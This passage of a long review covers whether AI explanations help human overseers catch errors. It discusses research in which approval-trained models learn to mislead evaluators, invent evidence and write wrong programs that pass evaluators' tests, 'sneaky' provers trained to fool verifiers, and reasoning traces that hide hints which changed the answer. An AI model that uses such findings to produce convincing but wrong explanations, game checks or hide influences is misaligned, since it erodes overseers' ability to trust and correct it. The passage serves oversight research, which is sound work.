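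An overseer who asks another AI to check the explanation faces the same difficulty, though the instructions make a large difference. An AI checker caught 31% of missing steps when asked to look for errors in general, and 79% when given a list of error types. In both cases, it wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. With the general request, a sound explanation was therefore about 1.2 times as likely to pass without a reported error as one with a missing step. With the list, it was about 3.8 times as likely. Asking specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but the checker then flagged half of the sound explanations too.

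### Explanations that did no clear harm

Some experiments have found no increase in over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on eight factual claims or call for more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Everyone could open two documents the AI had based its verdict on. One group also saw an explanation that quoted the documents in support of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

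People who saw no explanation used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for those who saw reasons for the verdict and 32.1% for those who saw reasons for the uncertainty. None of these differences was significant. But each group made only about 280 judgments of wrong verdicts, too few to rule out a ten-point rise from explanations that support the verdict.

Every group had the documents, including the group without explanations. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding an explanation to evidence people already have, but cannot show how much the evidence itself protected them. All but three people opened at least one document during the study, and nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In the group without explanations, 83% did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. Explanations thus led people to check less, although people in this experiment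 did not accept noticeably more mistakes as a result.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a seemingly more favourable result. 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, a statistically significant increase. The share of wrong advice they followed rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could be due to chance. Overall accuracy improved by about three percentage points.

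Accuracy rose with explanations because people followed the AI more often and the AI was usually right. The likelihood ratio was 1.2 with and without explanations, and the researchers found no significant difference between the effects on right and wrong advice. They warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

### Whether the explanation makes the answer easier to check

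*In Search of Verifiability* (Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, 2023) argues that explanations so often fail to improve decisions because they are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. For example, anyone can check a path drawn through a maze by tracing it to see whether it crosses a wall. But after reading a paragraph on why a student is likely to fail a course, the reader still can't check whether the student will fail. Fok and Weld add that most decisions on which people want an AI's advice are hard to verify, whatever the explanation.

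The published percentages are a rough test of this idea. In the table, accepting means ending up with the AI's answer or using its advice. In the two rows on moral judgments, it means reporting no error in the explanation. The tasks differ too much for small differences between rows to matter.

| What people judged | Source | Right or sound items accepted | Wrong or flawed items accepted | Likelihood ratio |
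|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions they were unsure about, after a chat | Jones and colleagues | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
| Questions they were sure about, after a chat | Jones and colleagues | 81% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Questions they were sure about, after a one-line message | Jones and colleagues | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| Moral reasoning with a missing step | *Critical or Compliant?* | 84.5% | 60.6% | 1.4 |
| Moral reasoning with a contradiction | *Critical or Compliant?* | 84.5% | 31.0% | 2.7 |
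| Car prices, no explanation | *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% | 60.0% | 1.2 |
| Car prices, with explanation | *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 74.6% | 62.3% | 1.2 |
| Factual claims with documents, no explanation | Warren and colleagues | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 |
| Factual claims with documents and reasons for the verdict | Warren and colleagues | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 |

The chats fit the account well. Students who were unsure had little knowledge to check the model's argument against, and they accepted true and false answers about equally often. Students who were sure of their answer could compare the model's claims with what they knew, and they did better. The one-line message gave them no claims to compare, and they no longer accepted true answers more often than false ones.

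People also seem to catch errors they can check on the page. They can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences and an invented detail by looking at the picture, but a missing step leaves them nothing to compare. Similarly, in the study by Danry and colleagues, deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less convincing on the five-point scale when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons given. Readers can notice this flaw without knowing whether the reasons are true.

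The explanations of car prices, incomes and exam results mostly restated facts people already had. As Fok and Weld's account would predict, they did not help people spot mistakes. For the factual claims, people had documents that could often show whether a claim was true, and they rejected most of the wrong verdicts with or without an explanation. Jain and colleagues' results with search evidence fit this pattern.

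Verifiability may explain when an explanation helps, but it does not explain why people are still convinced by one that gives them no way to check the answer. Marusich and colleagues found that neutral explanations raised acceptance, and a chat persuaded far more students of a false answer than a bare statement of it did.

Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they see that an explanation improved people's decisions and then conclude that it must have made the answer easier to verify. A fairer test would measure ease of verification beforehand, for example by timing how long people need to establish the right answer with and without the explanation. Researchers could then vary the evidence and the explanation separately, so that some people get both, some get one and some get neither. Warren and colleagues gave every group documents, so their experiment covers only half of that comparison.

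If Fok and Weld are right, the bus planner should ask for material that could prove the explanation wrong, such as arrival times from a line that already runs every six minutes. This data would test the rule about waiting times, but it would not reveal the lost riders, because the explanation contains no claim about them to check.

### From volunteers to expert overseers

None of these experiments tested professionals approving proposals in their own field. The participants were students and online volunteers, and their situation differed from an overseer's in ways that could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic.

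One difference is how much effort people put into reading the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025), 283 online volunteers predicted which university students would drop out, with suggestions from an AI. In 45% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it didn't follow it. They admit this was a poor test, because they put the instruction in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with what people already thought. A planner who has to approve a whole bus network will presumably read the explanation properly and should miss fewer of the visible errors.

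It is less clear how much extra reading helps. Volunteers who took more than twenty seconds over their final decision were right 67% of the time, while those who took less than two seconds were right 75% of the time. The slow decisions were probably harder, so this does not show that care is harmful, but it suggests that taking more time does little to make up for having nothing to check.

Experts also know more, and the chats suggest that knowledge helps people resist false arguments. This may help overseers less than hoped, because they most need the AI on questions beyond their own knowledge, where they resemble the unsure students. Danry and colleagues found that people who rated their knowledge of a headline's topic more highly were slightly more likely to believe the headline when it was false and came with a deceptive explanation. The study measured only self-reported knowledge, so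 actual expertise may have a different effect.

Other differences suggest that volunteers had an easier task than an overseer would. At least a quarter of the advice they saw was wrong, and in several studies the researchers warned them that it might be. An overseer whose AI is usually right will rarely see errors, and the mammogram study suggests that rare errors are easier to miss. Many volunteers also learned the correct answer within seconds, whereas the bus planner will wait a year for the first results, which fuel prices, roadworks and the weather will also have affected.

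Rejecting an answer also has different consequences in an experiment than at work. A volunteer who rejects an answer moves on to the next question. Even in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who called for more research did not have to do any. A planner who rejects the AI's plan has to find another one and justify the delay, which is a reason to accept a plausible explanation. But the planner will also be held responsible if the plan fails, which is a reason to check it more carefully. Which reason is stronger probably varies between offices.

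An AI used in an office is not normally instructed to deceive, so the acceptance rates for deliberate falsehoods may overstate how often people accept false explanations in everyday use. On the other hand, the models that argued for falsehoods ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-5, and newer models can write longer and better-informed arguments. Newer models also make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are likely to be hard for a reader of the explanation to notice.

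## Why wrong explanations convince, and how training on approval adds to it

The bus plan's explanation gives the planner almost nothing to check, yet it leaves them feeling that they understand the plan. This feeling comes partly from how people judge whether they have understood something. Training can add to the problem, because developers who reward an AI for answers people approve of also reward it for explanations that produce this feeling.

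### The feeling of having understood

The philosopher J. D. Trout calls this feeling the *sense of understanding*. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), he argues that scientists and laypeople use it as a cue that an explanation is correct, although it accompanies false explanations as readily as true ones. Darwin found natural selection a satisfying explanation and was right, but Ptolemy was just as satisfied with his mistaken belief that the earth lies at the centre of the universe. He thought it pointless to look for any other reason why heavy objects fall.

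Trout traces much of the feeling to two biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were. Three to six months after the trip, they asked people to recall their estimates, and 84% showed a hindsight bias. In general, people remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to things they believed had happened, and lower chances to things they believed had not. An explanation may work similarly, because it presents the conclusion together with the reasons. A planner who reads that trips will take 34 minutes, and why, may soon feel that they could have predicted the figure.

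The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which causes of death were most common and what odds they would give on being right. People who gave odds of 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99% of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Physicists, economists and demographers are also overconfident in their own subjects. A strict programme of feedback can remove the bias, but Trout points out that scientists don't get such feedback in their ordinary work, and neither do most overseers.

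These figures also show that people were right more often when they felt surer. The figures come from factual questions, and Trout assumes that explanations are no different. That is plausible, because people also overrate how well they can explain everyday devices (the illusion of explanatory depth). But the evidence supports treating confidence as a weak signal rather than ignoring it.

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defends relying on a sense of clarity, up to a point. Trout would have scientists rely on prediction and testing instead, but Nguyen replies that people with limited time cannot investigate everything fully, so they need a quick way to decide when they have thought enough. They can keep thinking while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear. This is reasonable in daily life, but anything that makes a matter seem clear too early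 also makes people stop looking for errors too early.

According to Nguyen, people who understand something find it easier to sort cases, see connections, explain new events and pass on what they know. A system of ideas that makes all this feel easy will therefore seem clear, even if it is false. It can even be easier to make a false system feel clear than a true one, because the false one doesn't have to fit the facts. Nguyen's examples include conspiracy theories, which have a ready explanation for every event, and single scores that sum up something complicated, such as a country's quality of life.

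The bus plan has both features. A planner who has learned the half-the-gap rule can use it to explain the wait on any line in the city, but will be wrong wherever buses bunch. The average trip time summarizes all the city's journeys in one number, which hides the riders who give up.

Nguyen offers this account as a plausible hypothesis that would explain many observations, not as an experimental result. If it is right, telling overseers to distrust clarity will have limited effect, because they still need some way to decide when to stop examining an explanation. *The dark side of clarity* (Nie, 2024) argues that feelings of clarity can compel belief in certain cases, so they may also be hard to overrule.

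### Details that satisfy without explaining

A 2008 experiment by Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues showed that irrelevant material can make an explanation more satisfying. They gave people descriptions of psychological findings and asked them to rate an explanation of each from −3 to +3. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding. Each kind came with or without a statement about the brain that added nothing to the reasoning.

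For example, people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation for this was that they have trouble taking another person's point of view, and the bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. The added statement was that brain scans link the effect to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports the original study's average ratings as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for bad ones. In the original study, the 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when the explanations mentioned the brain. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when a statement about the brain was added.

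The versions that mentioned the brain were also longer. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested length and mention of the brain separately and found that each raised ratings by about 0.2 points. In a second experiment, people chose between a good and a bad explanation, or said they were equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did. In a third experiment, plain references to "brain scans" worked as well as technical terms.

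Väth and colleagues repeated the rating task online with 430 people, from some without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. As before, mentioning the brain raised ratings, mostly among people with less expertise, but it didn't help bad explanations significantly more than good ones. People with more expertise weren't significantly better at telling the two apart, and even some experienced academics gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that only restated the finding. In a classroom version with 887 students and a single finding, mentioning the brain lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one.

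Across 60 experiments, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023, *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*) found that irrelevant neuroscience typically had small or moderate effects and did not improve people's actual understanding. It affected ratings of satisfaction and self-assessed understanding more than jury verdicts or judgments of how convincing something was. According to Farah and Hook (2013, *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”*), the related claim that brain images are especially persuasive has held up poorly.

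One irrelevant sentence will therefore rarely decide whether an overseer approves a plan. But an AI's explanation can combine many such features. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists others that people preferred in earlier studies, including greater length, more causes and labels that name a phenomenon without explaining it. A language model can easily add all of these, and training on approval will reinforce them if they win approval.

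### How selecting for approval weakens it as evidence

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's judgments of a model's outputs and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. The training therefore reinforces whatever people tend to approve of, which may be a better answer or a more convincing defence of a bad one.

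A simple calculation shows the effect on an overseer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one explanation of a sound plan convinces the overseer 75% of the time, and one explanation of an unsound plan 30% of the time. Now the AI drafts *n* explanations for each plan and shows only the most convincing one. If each draft's chance of convincing the overseer is independent of the others, the overseer refuses a plan only when every draft would have failed:

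acceptance rate after selection = 1 − (1 − acceptance rate for one draft)ⁿ

| Drafts per plan | Sound plans accepted | Unsound plans accepted | Likelihood ratio | False trust, if half of all plans are unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 30% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 2 | 94% | 51% | 1.8 | 35% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 1.3 | 43% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 94% | 1.1 | 49% |

The plans and the overseer are the same in every row. The overseer soon accepts sound plans about as often as possible, so further selection mostly raises acceptance of unsound ones. With eight drafts, acceptance is almost no evidence that a plan is sound.

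Real drafts are not independent, because some faults are noticeable no matter how the AI words its explanation. If the overseer always notices the fault in a third of the unsound plans, acceptance of unsound plans can never exceed 67%, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1.5 or above. Material that the overseer can check would help by making more faults impossible to hide.

Training on approval can also improve the plans themselves. If the AI proposes several plans and the overseer accepts sound ones more often, rewarding acceptance favours sound plans. The outcome depends on whether training more easily produces better plans or more convincing explanations. In either case, an auditor who has measured a model's likelihood ratio should measure it again after developers train the model on approvals.

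### What happened when researchers trained on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ordinary training methods and no instruction to deceive. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers knew the correct answers to the questions and had an average of 34 tests for each program.

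The researchers trained the question-answering model in two separate runs, one with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other with a reward model built from users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

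To compare the models before and after training, the researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, and 10 students who knew the programming language. They had dropped applicants who were careless or agreed blindly with the model during practice. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew which version of the model they were judging.

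| Task and reward | Change in share of outputs approved | Share of judgments that were wrong, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

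Approval rose in all three runs, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which items it got wrong cannot explain why those rates rose.

In the first run, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. If half of the model's answers were right, as they would be if it guessed, the error rates imply that evaluators initially accepted right answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but ended up accepting them about 17 points less often. In the second run, they still accepted right answers more often, but the difference fell from about 18 points to about 4.

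The evaluators stayed careful. Readers used the full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests with the trained one. The share of evaluators who got worse at judging ranged from 71% in the first run to 90% in the programming run, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

In a comparison run, the researchers trained the models in the same way but rewarded them only for correct answers, or for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and the false acceptance rate rose much less than in the approval runs. Most of the rise in the approval runs therefore depended on rewarding what evaluators would probably approve, not on reinforcement learning itself.

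### What the misleading answers had in common

When answering the questions, both versions of the model sometimes invented evidence or quoted the passage selectively. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and some arguments switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, the evidence looked relevant and the arguments stayed on one side, so readers could no longer use incoherence as a warning sign. Errors about cause and effect were also harder to see.

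Training changed the model's programs to suit the way people checked them. After training, wrong programs passed the evaluators' own tests more often, even though the evaluators wrote those tests only after training ended. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's programs also had more tangled logic and fewer of the fragile lines that evaluators looked for first. Evaluators who could not follow a program had to rely on their tests, the kind of check that training had rewarded the model for passing.

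Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs automatically from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than chance on the approval-trained model. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. An auditor should therefore not assume that a detector that has caught planted misleading answers will also catch unintended ones.

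### How far the result carries over

The models had 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. Larger models can solve more problems correctly, so training on approval may improve their answers more than it did here, but they can also write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger in today's models.

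Evaluators also had only three minutes, too little time for most people to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. They could look up a quotation but could not check whether the argument had left out something important. An overseer with a week would probably catch more of the invented evidence. However, the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, so unhurried feedback during training did not prevent the problem.

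In programming, the researchers chose a narrow reward. A developer who used all the tests would get a better result, as the comparison run showed. But this fix requires a reliable measure of correctness, which the bus planner does not have.

### Training for checkability

Rewarding correctness alone can also make a model's answers hard to judge. In the comparison run on questions, the model learned to choose better answers but not to argue well for them, and readers often said that they were unsure. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found a stronger effect in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging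 them.

Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained for *checkability*, using a model that writes solutions (the prover) and a much smaller model that judges them (the verifier). Ideally, the pair would meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

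In terms of the acceptance rates used for overseers, completeness requires the verifier to accept all sound solutions, and soundness requires a false acceptance rate of zero. Training can only approach this. It runs in rounds:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mixture that includes the provers' attempts from earlier rounds.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that do.
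3. Start the next round with the new convincing mistakes added to the verifier's training material.

This procedure still rewards convincing solutions, but the helpful prover must also be correct, and the verifier is repeatedly trained on the errors that fooled it. Both safeguards require known answers. The researchers also tested attacks without the correctness requirement, training other provers only to convince a fixed verifier. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, these attacks could push the share of correct solutions below 20%, until the verifier's fifth round of training made it harder to fool. A verifier ten times larger withstood the attacks after its first round, for as long as they ran.

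Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and correct much more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model rewarded only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*.

Encouragingly, practice against a small AI verifier also helped human readers, who took no part in the training. But the sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The method also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier one ten-thousandth the size of the prover made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

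Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid the loss of accuracy by training two models. Developers first train a solver purely to get correct answers, then train a translator to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a weaker system can check, without changing the answer. The translation should be faithful to the solver's solution as well as checkable. Faithfulness matters most when the solver is wrong, because a faithful translation would make the mistake easier to find, while one that merely sounded convincing would hide it.

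Neither method is ready for the bus plan. A program can score answers to grade-school problems, but a city has only a handful of past network redesigns with known results. A solution can also be easy to check without reporting how the AI found it. Kirchner and colleagues treat being easy to check and reporting the AI's actual reasoning as separate properties, and their training rewards only the first.

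## Checking whether the explanation reports how the AI reached its answer

Reading an explanation more closely does little to show whether it is faithful, because a true account of the AI's reasons and an invented one can look the same. To tell them apart, someone has to change something and run the AI again. The *hint test* changes the input to check whether the explanation leaves out something that affected the answer. The *step-removal test* changes the chain of thought to check whether the answer depended on it.

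### Changing the input

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, uses a version of the hint test that works for any multiple-choice question:

1. Ask the AI the question and save its answer and explanation.
2. Ask again with an addition that should carry no weight, such as a note that a professor favours option C. The hint should point to a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted one.
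4. In those cases, check whether the explanation says that the hint played a part.
5. Divide the number of explanations that do by the number of changed answers.

Instead of adding text, the tester can reorder the options so that the wrong one always comes first.

As an invented example, suppose the bus planner runs the original request twenty times, and then twenty times with an extra line saying that the depot manager would be glad to lose the nine routes. The AI withdraws all nine in five runs without the line and in fourteen runs with it, but always explains its plan only by the gaps between buses. The line then probably changed the plan in about nine runs, and the AI never mentions it. The planner can't tell which nine, because about five of the fourteen plans would have withdrawn all the routes anyway, and the AI was right not to mention the depot manager when explaining those.

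The test finds only influences that someone thought to vary. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Conmy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing models without planting any influence. They asked a model whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a superficially coherent argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. The planner could ask whether the new network is better than the old one and, in a fresh session, whether the old one is better than the new.

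### How often models mention what changed their answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test for chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put biased examples before a question, for instance with the correct answers in a telltale position. According to the summary in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model's answer followed the bias, but its chain of thought gave a different reason and never mentioned the examples.

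Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain includes what influenced the answer. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

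Young's own study, from March 2026, tested 12 models from nine families, nearly all *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of several hints. The five hints that added text changed the answer in about a third of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

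Young's second method searched for phrases such as "the professor said" and passed the remaining cases to three other AI judges. The table compares the results.

| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
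| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody stole the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the expert's opinion. Many chains probably name the professor without saying that the professor's view decided the answer, and the phrase search counts those as acknowledgments. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B from third to ninth, although Young writes that the ranking of models is stable across the two methods. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% here, against 39% in the study by Yanda Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and updates to the model may explain the difference. These rates therefore can't be used as a fixed score for a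 model.

Some of the answers probably changed by chance, not because of the hint. When Young reordered the options instead of adding a hint, the answer moved to the target in 186 of about 6,000 runs. If added text causes a similar number of chance changes, they could make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, though they would hardly affect the result for the stolen answer key. In these cases the hint didn't cause the change, so a chain of thought isn't incomplete for not mentioning it. Excluding them could raise the acknowledgment rate from 35.5% to nearly 50%.

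How much an overseer can detect also depends heavily on which text they read. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the visible answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, an overseer who reads only the final answer will miss influences that the trace would have revealed.

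### Hints that arrive through tools

AI systems now often search a user's email and files, where they can pick up preferences the user didn't state in the request. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this on 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The models answered contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. A cue to the user's leanings appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. The cue was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

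Gema and colleagues counted how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. They also calculated how often tailoring went unreported:

unreported tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose chain says so)

Across the four conditions, 43% to 58% of answers followed the preference. If half of a model's answers are tailored to the preference and the tailoring is disclosed in 80% of those cases, 10% of all its answers are tailored without disclosure. With a disclosure rate of 20%, that share is 40%.

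All 15 models reported tailoring their answers to a preference less often when the preference came through a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also reported tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference. Telling a model that someone would monitor its reasoning changed the gap between tools and user messages by at most 7 points. Asking it to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven models, but in some cases only because the model failed to report tailoring more often when the preference was in the user's message.

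As in Young's study, some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without a cue. Coincidence also can't easily explain why the model more often failed to report the same text when it came through a tool.

This is a more realistic danger than a fictional professor for a planner whose AI can read the office's email. An old message might show that the planner has always disliked one of the nine routes. The AI could then write a convincing case for withdrawing that route, and the planner would be especially inclined to agree. Neither of these 2026 comparisons tested the strongest closed models, which may report such influences more or less often.

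### Whether silence is a misreport

No explanation can list everything that influenced an answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test therefore mistakes incomplete explanations for false ones. They took chains of thought that had failed the test and replaced each one with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the failed chains, and in one setting it changed for 72%.

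Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain of thought. They took the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint and attached it to the question without the hint. As an invented example, suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% after its original chain and 45% after the substituted one. The question no longer contains the hint, so the substituted chain must account for the extra 35 points. They found effects of this kind in three small models, even when the chain never mentioned the hint. In those cases, the hint had changed the argument in the chain, which made the hinted answer more likely.

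This is good evidence that such chains help produce the answer, but it gives an overseer little reassurance. If an expert's name led the AI to look for reasons to agree with the expert, the overseer still doesn't know that the name prompted the search, even though those reasons may have produced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and found that at least one often mentioned the hint. For one small model and the professor hint, at least one of sixteen chains mentioned it nearly 90% of the time. They take the steady rise in mentions with more samples as a sign that the chains are incomplete, but the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of samples whatever the cause. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, sixteen chains would include a mention 89% of the time. Their stronger evidence is that extra samples barely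 increased mentions of hints in metadata or visual markers, so some influences stay hidden however many chains are sampled.

The AI judge in this study found only 31% of the mentions, and only 36% of those it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. An auditor should read several chains for the same request, because one may mention what the others leave out.

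### Changing the chain of thought

The step-removal test goes as follows:

1. Save the AI's chain of thought and its answer.
2. Delete one step, replace it with a mistaken one, or cut the chain off at that point.
3. Have the AI continue from there.
4. Compare the new answer, or the next step, with the original, and repeat for the other steps.

In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The AI correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2% from a list of options. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. The AI continued from the false figure and arrived at 6%, which was not on the list, then chose 4.67%, so its answer evidently depended on that step.

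They ran such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, which suggests that the model had usually settled on an answer before it wrote any reasons. On seven of the eight sets, the chain of thought changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the large model, probably because the large model could answer more of the questions without it.

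An unchanged answer doesn't always mean that the AI ignored the written reasoning, because it may have noticed the planted mistake. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered numbers in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, then read the continuations by hand. Sometimes the model pointed out the mistake and corrected it. At other times it reached the right answer without comment, although that answer did not follow from the altered text. Only the silent corrections suggest that the answer came from somewhere other than the text, so a tester has to read the continuations as well as count the answers.

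A newer method leaves the text as the AI wrote it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, stop the chain before and after a step and have the model finish it 50 times from each point. They define the step's importance as

importance = chance of reaching the original answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error and should check. The two passages look equally important, but only the second changed the chance of reaching the original answer. In that passage, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

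Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable judges did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the measurements would allow. Training a judge for the task helped a lot with chains of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one.

This method takes a lot of computation, since a chain of 300 steps needs about 15,000 continuations. It can also underestimate the importance of steps the model was going to write anyway. If every continuation would include the same calculation, adding it doesn't change the chance of reaching the answer, even though the answer may depend on it. *Thought Anchors* (2025) calls such sentences overdetermined, and reports that when the model rewrites a calculation or an expression of uncertainty, it usually produces another sentence of the same type.

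### Whether readers can see which steps matter

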